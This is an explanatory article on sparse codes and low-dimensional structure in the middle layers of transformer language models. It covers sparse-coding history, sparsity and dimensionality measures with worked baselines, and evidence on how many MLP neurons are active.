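# Sparse and low-dimensional representations in the middle layers of transformer language models

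## Hidden representations and sparse codes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. Each layer revises this vector, and after the last layer the model uses it to predict the next token. The vectors partway through are the model's hidden representations. Training sets the numbers in them without anyone assigning the numbers meanings, so researchers have to work out what they represent.

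A representation is sparse if each input activates only a few channels out of many, where a channel is any unit counted as active or inactive. It is low-dimensional if the vectors for all inputs lie near a space with far fewer dimensions than the vectors have numbers. Neither property implies the other. Suppose each vector has 1,000 numbers. If each input activates only five of them, and different inputs activate different sets of five, the representation is sparse, but the vectors together can still span all 1,000 dimensions. If instead every vector is a nonzero multiple of one fixed vector that has no zeros in it, the representation is one-dimensional, but every number in every vector is active.

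### One transformer layer

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the current vector and adds it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers pass information to later layers through the stream, which does no computation of its own.

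A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens: each of several attention heads scores how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one, reads a narrow slice of their streams (often 64 or 128 dimensions), averages what it read according to the scores, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number in the longer vector, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. Leaving out the normalization before each part, and writing $x$ for one token's stream:

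$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{mid}} + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x_{\text{mid}})$$

The entries of $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x_{\text{mid}})$ are the MLP neurons. The ReLU, a common choice of $\sigma$, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU neuron can be off, meaning exactly zero.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the neurons of every layer share the same stream. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a 50-layer model. By layer 25, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to one, and about as many neurons will read from it afterwards. Elhage and colleagues expect vectors in such a bottleneck to be unusually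 hard to interpret. They also saw hints that some neurons free up space by reading information from the stream and writing its negative back, which would erase it.

Token identity seems to take up little of the space. The same researchers looked for the directions in which embeddings vary most. They found that in models with wide streams, the embeddings and the vectors that convert the final stream into predictions are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. This leaves the other dimensions available for what the layers in between compute.

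Most of that computation has to happen in the middle layers, between the early layers, which stay close to the input tokens, and the last layers, which prepare the prediction. There is no agreed border between these groups. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, and "the middle" could mean layer 48 alone or everything from layer 20 to layer 80. A result about middle layers is therefore hard to use without the layer numbers.

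### Where sparse coding comes from

Sparse coding began as a theory of the brain. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) traces it to Horace Barlow, who argued around 1960 that sensory pathways recode their input to remove redundancy. In 1994 David Field argued that natural images are well suited to a code in which each unit is inactive for most inputs and fires strongly when its preferred structure is present.

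Two years later Field and Bruno Olshausen turned this into an algorithm. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, describe an image patch as a weighted sum of a fixed set of patterns. In today's notation,

$$x = Da + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is the input vector, the columns of the matrix $D$ are the patterns (the dictionary), $a$ holds one weight per pattern, and $\varepsilon$ is the error left over. The code is sparse if most entries of $a$ are zero. To find $D$ and $a$, the algorithm minimizes a cost with two terms:

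$$\|x - Da\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes activity spread over many weights, and $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. With $S(a_i) = |a_i|$, one of the options they tried, the penalty for a weight vector of length 1 is 1 if all the weight is on a single pattern and about 1.41 if it is split evenly between two. The algorithm finds the best weights for each image while holding the dictionary fixed, then adjusts the dictionary slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

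They trained it on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 image presentations, most of the 192 learned patterns were small, oriented edges at various scales, much like the patterns that drive simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, instead produces patterns that spread over the whole patch when applied to natural images. PCA suits data shaped like a Gaussian cloud, but images made of edges do not have that shape, so a method that looks only for high-variance directions misses the edges.

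The theory also allows an overcomplete dictionary, which *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) defines as one with more elements than the input has effective dimensions. Many choices of $a$ can then rebuild the same $x$, and the sparsity penalty determines which one is used. The 1996 run used 192 patterns for 256 pixels, so its dictionary was not overcomplete by pixel count.

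The sparsity penalty pushes small weights towards zero whatever the dictionary, so a sparse $a$ is weak evidence on its own that the images have sparse structure. Olshausen and Field measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are very large. It was already 7.0 with a dictionary of random patterns, and it rose to 20 after training. This increase is better evidence, since the trained dictionary reconstructed the images with an error of only 10% of their variance. They also tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped, which shows that it can find sparse structure when it is there.

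A sparse code sits between two extremes that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences*, compare. In a local code, exactly one unit stands for each item, so 100 on-off units can represent 100 items. In a dense code any combination of units may be on, which gives $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$. With exactly five of the 100 units on, the count is

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

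which is tiny next to the dense figure and still over 75 million patterns where the local code has 100. What a sparse code gives up in capacity it gains in readability. A later stage can learn to respond to a few active units more easily than to a pattern across all of them, and learning something new about one item disturbs fewer others. A local code disturbs none, but it also shares nothing between similar items, so a lesson about one cannot carry over to the next.

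Chen and colleagues write that sparsity is relative and has no clear threshold. They describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers recorded the visual cortex of awake macaques and found that a natural picture activated about 0.5% of the neurons, and that each neuron responded strongly to fewer than 0.5% of the pictures. The first figure measures how many units are active for one input, and the second measures how often one unit is active across inputs. Ramos and colleagues point out that two codes can activate the same number of units per input while one spreads its activity over the whole population and the other reuses the same few units every time. If a population of 100 units uses the same five for every input, its code has, in effect, only five dimensions. Only the code that spreads its activity is sparse in the full sense.

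Neurons use a great deal of energy on each spike, and estimates of the brain's energy budget imply a limit on how many can fire at once. This argument for sparsity does not apply to a transformer run with ordinary matrix multiplication, where multiplying by zero takes as much computation as multiplying by any other number. If the transformer's representations are sparse, the reason has to be in the data or in training.

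### Sparse in which channels?

For a picture the raw channels are obvious: they are pixels. A transformer offers several candidates, and they can give opposite answers about the same vector. One can count MLP neurons. One can count the coordinates of the residual stream, meaning the individual numbers in the vector. Or one can learn a dictionary of directions and count how many of them it takes to rebuild the vector, usually with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained for that purpose. (A more recent proposal counts directions tied to the words a model could output.)

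Sparsity depends on the choice of axes. The vector (5, 0) has one active coordinate, but if the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector becomes roughly (3.54, 3.54), which has two. Rotation does not change dimension, since a flat sheet of points stays flat. Any single vector can be made perfectly sparse by pointing one axis along it, so a claim of sparsity is meaningful only if the same set of axes gives sparse codes for many inputs.

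*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis (a set of axes) privileged if something in the architecture makes its directions special. The MLP neurons have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each of them separately. For example, a ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If one first rotates the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). So rotating the neurons' axes changes what the network computes. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

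The residual stream has no such nonlinearity. Layers read from it by multiplying with a matrix and write to it by adding the output of another matrix. If one replaces every stream vector $x$ by $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation, and adjusts the matrices to match, the reading step becomes

$$(W_{\text{in}}R^{\top})(Rx) = W_{\text{in}}x$$

and the MLP receives exactly the input it had before. On this argument the third coordinate of the stream is no more meaningful than any random direction, and counting active coordinates would be counting an accident.

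Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, used a trained model with 200 million parameters to test whether the architecture depends on the choice of axes. The usual normalization step treats individual coordinates slightly differently, so they trained a version with a normalization that is the same in every rotated basis, and it performed just as well. Then they rotated the whole model at random. The loss, initially about 3.02, rose by less than the difference between two training runs with different random starting points, which shows that the architecture does not depend on the choice of axes.

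Something in training makes the vectors favour the standard axes. In the same study, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values in a typical layer of the standard model. In some models, a few coordinates of a few tokens grow far larger, which is known as massive activations. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates of a stream vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, with a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation.

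The 2023 paper tentatively attributes the special coordinates to Adam, the optimizer that adjusts the weights during training. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so its results depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a follow-up on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with plain stochastic gradient descent. If the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, gradient descent arrives at the same model as it would without the rotation, while Adam arrives at a different one. This shows how Adam could be responsible, but the 2023 paper does not treat the question as settled. It does give good reason to think that the special coordinates are a by-product, since models trained with random rotations between the layers and the stream learned equally well and had no outliers in the stream. A few coordinates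 can therefore stand out without being the units in which the model encodes information.

The case for counting learned directions rests on superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a clause being a description or a token naming a particular person. Because the directions overlap, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference does more harm when features often occur together. Two independent features that are each active half the time are both active on a quarter of inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, both are active on only one input in 10,000, so sharing dimensions causes little interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a small network that compressed 20 artificial features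 into five dimensions and reconstructed them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. As the researchers made the features rarer, the network stored more than five, at first by placing two features in opposite directions along the same line. They caution that it is very unclear what carries over from such toy networks to real ones.

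If superposition holds in language models, a stream vector could have no zeros among its coordinates and still be the sum of a few feature directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that sparse coding is then the right tool for recovering the features. They rely on compressed sensing, the mathematics of when a long, mostly zero vector can be recovered after being compressed into fewer dimensions. The guarantee assumes that sparse features exist and add up linearly, which is disputed for trained language models.

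Depth complicates the matter further because the stream accumulates the output of every layer. Consider a hypothetical model with a stream of 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 neurons per layer, of which only 1% are active for a given token. Each layer is sparse, with 40 active neurons, but by layer 25 the stream holds the contributions of 1,000 active neurons, as many as it has dimensions, plus everything attention has added. A researcher who counts neurons inside one layer and another who examines the stream at the same depth could therefore reach opposite conclusions from correct measurements. Positions on sparsity in the middle layers thus differ over which channels are sparse and at which depth.

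## Measuring sparsity and dimension

Sparsity measures describe a single vector, while dimension measures describe a set of vectors. Some formulas for the two look alike and share a name, so published values are easy to misread.

### One vector

The L0 of a vector $h = (h_1, \dots, h_d)$ is the number of entries that are not zero:

$$\|h\|_0 = \#\{i : h_i \neq 0\}$$

L0, the number of nonzero entries in a vector, works for channels that can be exactly off, such as ReLU neurons. A coordinate of the residual stream is a sum of many contributions and is almost never exactly zero, so the L0 of a stream vector usually equals the width of the stream. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, point out that L0 treats a minute value the same as a large one, which makes it useless for noisy data. Counting only the entries above a threshold helps, but then the result depends on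 the threshold.

Top-k Energy needs no threshold. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, define a vector's energy as the sum of its squared entries and compute the share that lies in the largest k% of coordinates:

$$E_k(h) = \frac{\sum_{i \in T_k} h_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

Here $T_k$ is the set of the largest k% of coordinates by absolute value. A vector with one 3 and nine 1s has an energy of 18. The largest coordinate accounts for 9 of this, so the vector's Top-10% Energy is 0.5.

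Hoyer sparsity compares the sum of the absolute values, $\|h\|_1$, with the ordinary length, $\|h\|_2$:

$$\text{Hoyer}(h) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \|h\|_1 / \|h\|_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is nonzero. A vector with one 3 and nine 1s scores about 0.15, so Hoyer values are not comparable with Top-k Energy values.

Hurley and Rickard tested 15 such measures against six requirements, most of which come from economists' work on inequality. If the entries are people's wealth, sparsity should fall when a rich person gives to a poor one or when everyone receives the same sum. It should stay the same when all fortunes double or when an identical population joins the first. It should rise when one person becomes enormously rich or when penniless people arrive. Only the Gini index met all six:

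$$\text{Gini}(h) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \big|\,|h_i| - |h_j|\,\big|}{2d\,\|h\|_1}$$

The numerator of the Gini index sums the differences in magnitude between all pairs of entries, counting each pair in both orders. Appending a copy of a vector to itself leaves the Gini index unchanged but changes Hoyer sparsity. For example, the Gini index is 0.5 for both (1, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0), while Hoyer sparsity falls from 1 to 0.59. For a vector of 1,000 entries, though, Hoyer sparsity changes by only about 1%.

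None of these values means much without a baseline. Suppose the entries of a long vector are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The largest 10% are those beyond about ±1.645, and with $\varphi$ for the Gaussian density, their share of the energy is

$$2 \times 1.645 \times \varphi(1.645) + 0.10 \approx 0.44$$

A vector of 1,000 Gaussian random numbers has a Top-10% Energy of about 0.44, which could be mistaken for strong concentration. Its Top-5% Energy is about 0.28, its Hoyer sparsity is about 0.21, and its Gini index is about 0.41.

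Jin and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial set of linked facts and tracked the Top-5% Energy of its last layer. It rose from about 0.275 to about 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, then fell to about 0.278 by step 5,000. They describe the rise as feature selection and the fall as consolidation. The Gaussian baseline is 0.279, so the vectors at the start and end were no more concentrated than random ones, and the peak was only about four percentage points above the baseline. The trained vectors may still be sparse along other axes, which Top-5% Energy cannot detect because it is computed from the coordinates.

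A single large entry can raise Top-10% Energy well above the baseline. In a standard Gaussian vector of 1,000 entries, setting one entry to 30 raises the value from 0.44 to about 0.70, although the other 999 entries remain dense. If the same coordinate is large for every input, as is often the case with massive activations, the high value does not indicate a sparse code.

### A set of vectors

To measure dimension, stack $n$ vectors of $d$ numbers as the rows of a matrix $X$ and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$. The square of the first is the energy of the whole set along the direction that captures the most. The square of the second is the energy along the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Dividing by the total gives each direction's share:

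$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

If one subtracts the average vector from every row beforehand, which is called centring, the directions are the principal components and the shares are shares of variance. The common measures all follow from these shares:

$$\text{share of PC1} = p_1, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

$$\text{matrix-based entropy } H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}$$

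When $K$ directions carry equal shares of the variance and the rest carry none, the participation ratio and the effective rank both equal $K$, the entropy is $\log K$, and the share of PC1 is $1/K$. The participation ratio is more commonly written as $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Small eigenvalues barely affect it, although each nonzero one adds one to the ordinary rank. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is 20, the 20 largest components typically explain 70 to 80% of the variance.

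The measures give different values when directions carry unequal shares of the variance. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that the participation ratio is never larger than the effective rank, and the gap can be wide. Suppose one direction carries half the variance and 100 others split the rest evenly. The participation ratio is about 4, the effective rank is 20, and the number of components needed to reach 99% of the variance is 99. All three figures are correct, but they differ because the participation ratio mostly reflects the dominant direction, while the 99% cutoff mostly reflects the low-variance ones.

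"Effective rank" has several meanings. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports two versions. The first, RankMe, takes the entropy of the singular values without squaring them or centring the data. The second centres the data, rescales every coordinate to the same variance, and takes the entropy of the squared singular values. Omitting the square gives more weight to directions with small singular values. In the example above, if the data are already centred, it raises the effective rank from 20 to about 89. Rescaling the coordinates removes the extra variance of outlier coordinates, which may be what a researcher wants to study. Jin and colleagues use the name for a measure of sparsity in a single vector. They compute $e^H$ from each coordinate's share of the vector's energy and divide by $d$. The Gaussian baseline for this measure is about 0.48.

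Centring the vectors, by subtracting their mean, can greatly change their measured dimension. Suppose every vector is the sum of one fixed vector of length 10 and a random vector of length 1 that is spread evenly over 1,000 directions. Without centring, the participation ratio is about 1.02, because the fixed vector, which determines where the cloud of points lies, dominates. Centring removes the fixed vector, so the ratio reflects only how the points vary and rises to about 1,000.

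These measures also depend on what the rows of the matrix represent. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) computes matrix-based entropy without centring, using the tokens of one prompt as rows. A 50-token prompt has at most 50 rows, so its effective rank cannot exceed 50 in any model. Other studies take one token from each of thousands of texts, which measures the variety across texts.

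Small samples bias the participation ratio downwards. Its denominator is, up to a constant, the average squared similarity between pairs of inputs. In a finite sample some of these pairs consist of an input and itself, which makes the average too large. For $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons, both sampled from much larger populations, Chun and colleagues derive the approximation

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{\text{measured}}\right] \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true}}$$

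Researchers can read every coordinate of a language model's activations, so they sample only the inputs and the $1/Q$ term drops out. If the true dimension is 500, the measured dimension with 500 inputs is about 250. Chun and colleagues correct this bias by averaging only over distinct inputs, and over distinct neurons if neurons are sampled too. Their approximation assumes vectors of similar length, so it fails when a few tokens have massive activations.

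### Intrinsic dimension

All the measures in the previous section count straight directions. A curve that winds through space may need hundreds of them, although the distance along the curve is enough to locate any point on it. Intrinsic dimension is meant to count the numbers needed to locate a point, which for a curve is one. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) presents TwoNN, a method that estimates intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points.

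1. For each point, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest.
2. Compute the ratio $\mu = r_2 / r_1$.
3. Sort all $N$ ratios from smallest to largest, and let $F(\mu)$ be the fraction of ratios up to $\mu$.
4. Discard the largest 10% of the ratios.
5. Plot $-\log(1 - F(\mu))$ against $\log \mu$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimated dimension.

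To see why, assume that the points near some chosen point are spread evenly in $d$ dimensions. Draw a ball around the chosen point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside. The ratio exceeds $\mu$ if the nearest neighbour falls within a smaller ball, whose radius is $r_2/\mu$. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so the probability is

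$$P(\text{ratio} > \mu) = \mu^{-d}$$

Taking logarithms gives $-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = d \log \mu$, the line in step 5. The density of the points cancels out, and it only has to be roughly constant as far as each point's second neighbour.

One shortcut is to estimate the dimension from the median ratio alone, as $\log 2 / \log \mu_{\text{median}}$, because half the ratios lie above the median (*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, 2026). Another is the maximum-likelihood estimate $(N-1)/\sum_i \log \mu_i$, which uses all the ratios (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, 2021). The median ratio falls from 1.41 in two dimensions to 1.07 in ten and 1.035 in 20, so high dimensions are harder to measure because small errors in the distances matter more.

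Facco and colleagues tested TwoNN on sets of 2,500 points with known dimension. It estimated 13.91 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, which is a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Counting straight directions would give three for the Swiss roll. Step 4 is needed when a set has many extreme points. For one such 20-dimensional set, the estimate was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the largest tenth.

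Noise is a bigger problem. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, so that a single number determined each position, and then added a little noise. TwoNN estimated 2.99 dimensions instead of 1, because each point's two nearest neighbours were so close that their distances depended on the noise, which is three-dimensional. More data can make this worse by bringing neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and look for a range where it stays constant. For a plane with slight noise in 20 other directions, the estimate levelled off at 2 with about 1,000 points and climbed again as they added more.

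Denti and colleagues' alternative, GRIDE, keeps all the points and looks at more distant neighbours. In the form common for language models it uses the ratio $\mu = r_{2k}/r_k$ of the distances to the $2k$-th and the $k$-th neighbour. Under the same assumption of locally even density, this ratio has the probability density

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^{d} - 1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\;\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1$$

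where $B$ is the beta function, a normalizing constant. A computer finds the $d$ that makes the observed ratios most likely. With $k = 1$ the formula reduces to TwoNN. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, describe how to choose $k$: if it is too small the estimate reflects noise, if it is too large it reflects the curvature of the set, and one looks for a range in between where the estimate is stable.

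Both methods need far more data when the dimension is high, because the number of points needed to fill a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension. Denti and colleagues therefore advise reading high estimates as lower bounds. For example, an estimate of 50 from 10,000 texts suggests that the true dimension is at least 50.

A set's intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the number of independent directions it spans, but it can exceed the participation ratio. A Gaussian cloud in which one direction carries half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally has an intrinsic dimension of 101 and a participation ratio of about 4. Such differences also appear in real models. Cheng and Antonello measured each layer of the open language model Pythia 6.9B using the intrinsic dimension estimator GRIDE, a 99% variance cutoff and the participation ratio. They then correlated each measure with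 how well the layers predicted brain scans of people listening to stories. The average correlation was 0.90 for GRIDE, 0.86 for the cutoff and −0.05 for the participation ratio.

### Sparse and low-dimensional are independent

Five artificial sets of 1,000-coordinate vectors show how the measures combine. A one-hot vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The values are for uncentred vectors and very large samples.

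| Set of vectors | L0 | Top-10% Energy | Participation ratio | Share of top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot, spread evenly over all coordinates | 1 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Multiples of one fixed one-hot vector | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiples of the all-ones vector | 1,000 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| One-hot, after one random rotation of all vectors | 1,000 | about 0.44 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Independent Gaussian entries | 1,000 | about 0.44 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

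Every combination of sparse or dense with low- or high-dimensional occurs in the table. (Centring would lower the first participation ratio to 999, because one-hot vectors have a common average.)

The two bottom rows are the same in every column, although the sets are very different. Telling them apart requires looking for a dictionary. The rotated one-hot vectors take only 1,000 distinct values, so with those 1,000 directions as the dictionary, each vector needs exactly one of them. The Gaussian vectors have no such description. They remain Gaussian under any rotation, and the 100 best coordinates for each vector still capture only 44% of its energy.

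### Many small subspaces

With a dictionary, each input can be low-dimensional while the whole set is high-dimensional. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, write the hypothesis for a layer's activation vector as

$$x \approx \alpha_{i_1} f_{i_1} + \dots + \alpha_{i_k} f_{i_k}, \qquad \alpha_{i_j} \geq 0, \quad k \ll d$$

where the $f$ are $m$ feature directions and only the $k$ features present in the input appear in the sum. Once it is known which features are present, $k$ numbers determine $x$, so $x$ lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace. Another input with other features lies in a different one. All the inputs together lie in a union of subspaces.

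The simplest case is the three axes of ordinary space. If every point lies on one of the axes, a single number locates it once the axis is known, yet no plane contains all three axes. A realistic dictionary has far more subspaces. With 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions and five active at a time, there are

$$\binom{10{,}000}{5} \approx 8 \times 10^{17}$$

of them. Each has five dimensions, and if the features are equally common and point in varied directions, the participation ratio of the whole set is close to 1,000. PCA looks for a single subspace that suits all inputs, and here it finds no small one.

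Estimates of intrinsic dimension use only neighbouring points, so in principle they should recover the five dimensions of each subspace. They do when each subspace contains many points. With $8 \times 10^{17}$ subspaces and 10,000 texts, however, hardly any two texts share all their features, so a point's nearest neighbours lie in other subspaces and the estimate can be well above five. A high intrinsic dimension is therefore compatible with a sparse code, as is a high participation ratio. A low value for the whole set would be harder to reconcile with a rich sparse code, because a few directions allow few different combinations of features.

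For a learned dictionary, sparsity usually means the L0 of the coefficients $\alpha$. Deng and colleagues tested this measure on artificial data with a known number of active features and found that it was too high, because the fitting procedure tends to leave small coefficients on inactive features. The sum of the coefficients divided by the largest one, averaged over inputs, gave better results. For the coefficients (4, 4, 4, 0.01, 0.01), the L0 is 5, while this ratio is about 3. The ratio followed the true number closely up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also became less reliable when the true features far outnumbered the dimensions, because sums of many overlapping directions start to look Gaussian.

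### Controls

A claim about the middle layers needs comparisons that rule out simpler explanations. For claims about coordinates, the most direct comparison is to apply the same random rotation to all the vectors and measure again. If Top-10% Energy falls from 0.60 to 0.44, the original axes are special, whereas if it hardly changes, they are not. Elhage and colleagues used this method to show that the high kurtosis of residual stream coordinates depends on the axes. The comparison can't be used for participation ratio, entropy or intrinsic dimension, because these depend only on singular values or distances, which rotation leaves unchanged.

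Comparing a trained model with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of a result is due to training. A ReLU neuron with random weights is off for about half of all inputs, so half the neurons in a layer can be inactive without any training. Cheng and Antonello made a similar comparison using checkpoints saved during the training of Pythia 6.9B. They found that a peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers emerged and moved during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

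Randomly shuffling each coordinate's values across inputs, separately for each coordinate, keeps its distribution, including any extreme values, but removes the relationships between coordinates. If a dictionary describes the shuffled vectors as sparsely and accurately as the real ones, it has not found features that combine several coordinates. A stricter variant replaces the data with Gaussian vectors that have the same covariance, and therefore the same principal components, but no sparse structure beyond them. Deng and colleagues used a plain Gaussian and other non-sparse artificial data as references.

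The first token needs separate treatment. Let $M$ be the squared length of its vector and $R$ the total squared length of all the other vectors in the prompt. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that

$$\sigma_1^2 \geq M + \alpha R$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of $R$ that lies along the first token's direction. The right-hand side is the energy of the whole set along that direction, and the top direction must capture at least as much. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, the first vector has length 1,000 and all the others have length 1. Then the top direction carries at least 99.9% of the energy and the effective rank is at most about 1.01, even if the other 999 vectors are all perpendicular to one another. When the researchers stopped the first layer's MLP from writing to the first token in LLaMA3 8B, the model's sharp drop in entropy did not occur. A low-dimensionality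 claim should therefore give the result without the first token, and without any other token whose vector is far longer than the rest.

The last comparison is with principal components, using the same number of coefficients per vector. If a dictionary rebuilds each vector from five active directions, the natural comparison is a reconstruction from the top five principal components. This favors the dictionary, because it can use a different five directions for each input. With 10,000 directions, recording which five it used takes about 60 bits, nearly as much as two more 32-bit coefficients, so six or seven components would be a fairer comparison.

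Choosing components separately for each vector captures more energy even when the data has no structure. In a Gaussian cloud spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, a fixed set of 100 components captures 10% of the energy, while the best 100 for each vector capture 44%. A comparison between a sparse dictionary and PCA should therefore include a second version of PCA that selects its components for each input. If the dictionary beats only the fixed version, the gain may come entirely from this selection. The case for the dictionary's particular directions depends on how far it beats the flexible version.

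## The case that few neurons are active

The most direct case for a sparse code concerns the MLP neurons, because they have a privileged basis and the active ones can be counted without a learned dictionary. The claim is that trained language models already use a sparse code there, in that for any one token, most of a layer's neurons are off or contribute so little that the model would do as well without them.

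The first reports of sparse activations date from 2022 to 2024. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) documented them in many kinds of ReLU transformer, across depths and types of data. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) showed that ReLU could replace a smoother activation function in an older family of models with almost no loss of quality. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, classifiers that read only a handful of neurons, and found single neurons in middle layers that seemed to track one property, such as the language of a text. CRATE, an architecture that researchers later adapted to language, replaces the MLP with a step of a sparse-coding algorithm. Its activations are sparse by design, so they are weak evidence about ordinary models.

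### Exact zeros

ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so L0 gives the number of active neurons directly. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted zeros because activations that are mostly zeros take up less memory during training. Both of its models use squared ReLU, which squares the positive values and leaves the zeros unchanged.

Nemotron-H-8B, an open model from Nvidia, has 21,504 neurons in each MLP. Over about a million tokens of web text, 92.73% of the activations were zero, which leaves about 1,560 active neurons per token in an average layer. The share barely changed with the text, and even in the densest of 256 batches, 91.76% were zero. However, Nemotron-H is only partly a transformer. Of its 52 blocks, 24 are MLPs, four are attention blocks, and 24 are Mamba blocks, which pass information between tokens through a running summary.

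Zhu and colleagues trained Modded-NanoGPT, an ordinary transformer with 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and counted zero activations every 300 steps. About 50% of the activations were zero at the start, as expected with random weights, and the share rose quickly to about 82%. Nothing in the loss rewarded zeros, so ordinary training caused the drop in active neurons.

Three of Nemotron-H's MLPs together still have about 4,700 active neurons for a typical token, more than the 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream to which they add their outputs.

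### Training for fewer active neurons

Most current models use a gated MLP, in which two matrices read from the stream and each neuron is the product of their outputs:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the two vectors multiply entry by entry. If $\sigma$ is a ReLU, a negative entry of $W_{\text{gate}}\,x$ sets the gate to zero, so the neuron's activation is exactly zero.

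Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models of this kind from scratch. The one they studied most has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, each with 5,632 neurons. After ordinary training, an average of 911 neurons per layer were active for each token. (They describe this as "more than 20% sparsity", but 911 of 5,632 means that about 84% were zero.) They then trained the model again with a penalty added to the loss:

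$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + c \cdot \overline{|h|}$$

Here $\overline{|h|}$ is the average absolute activation over all neurons, layers and tokens, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Olshausen and Field's sparse coding could use the same penalty, but balanced it against reconstruction error rather than next-token prediction loss. The slope of an absolute value stays the same however small the activation gets, so the penalty keeps shrinking the activation of a neuron that barely helps the prediction until it reaches zero.

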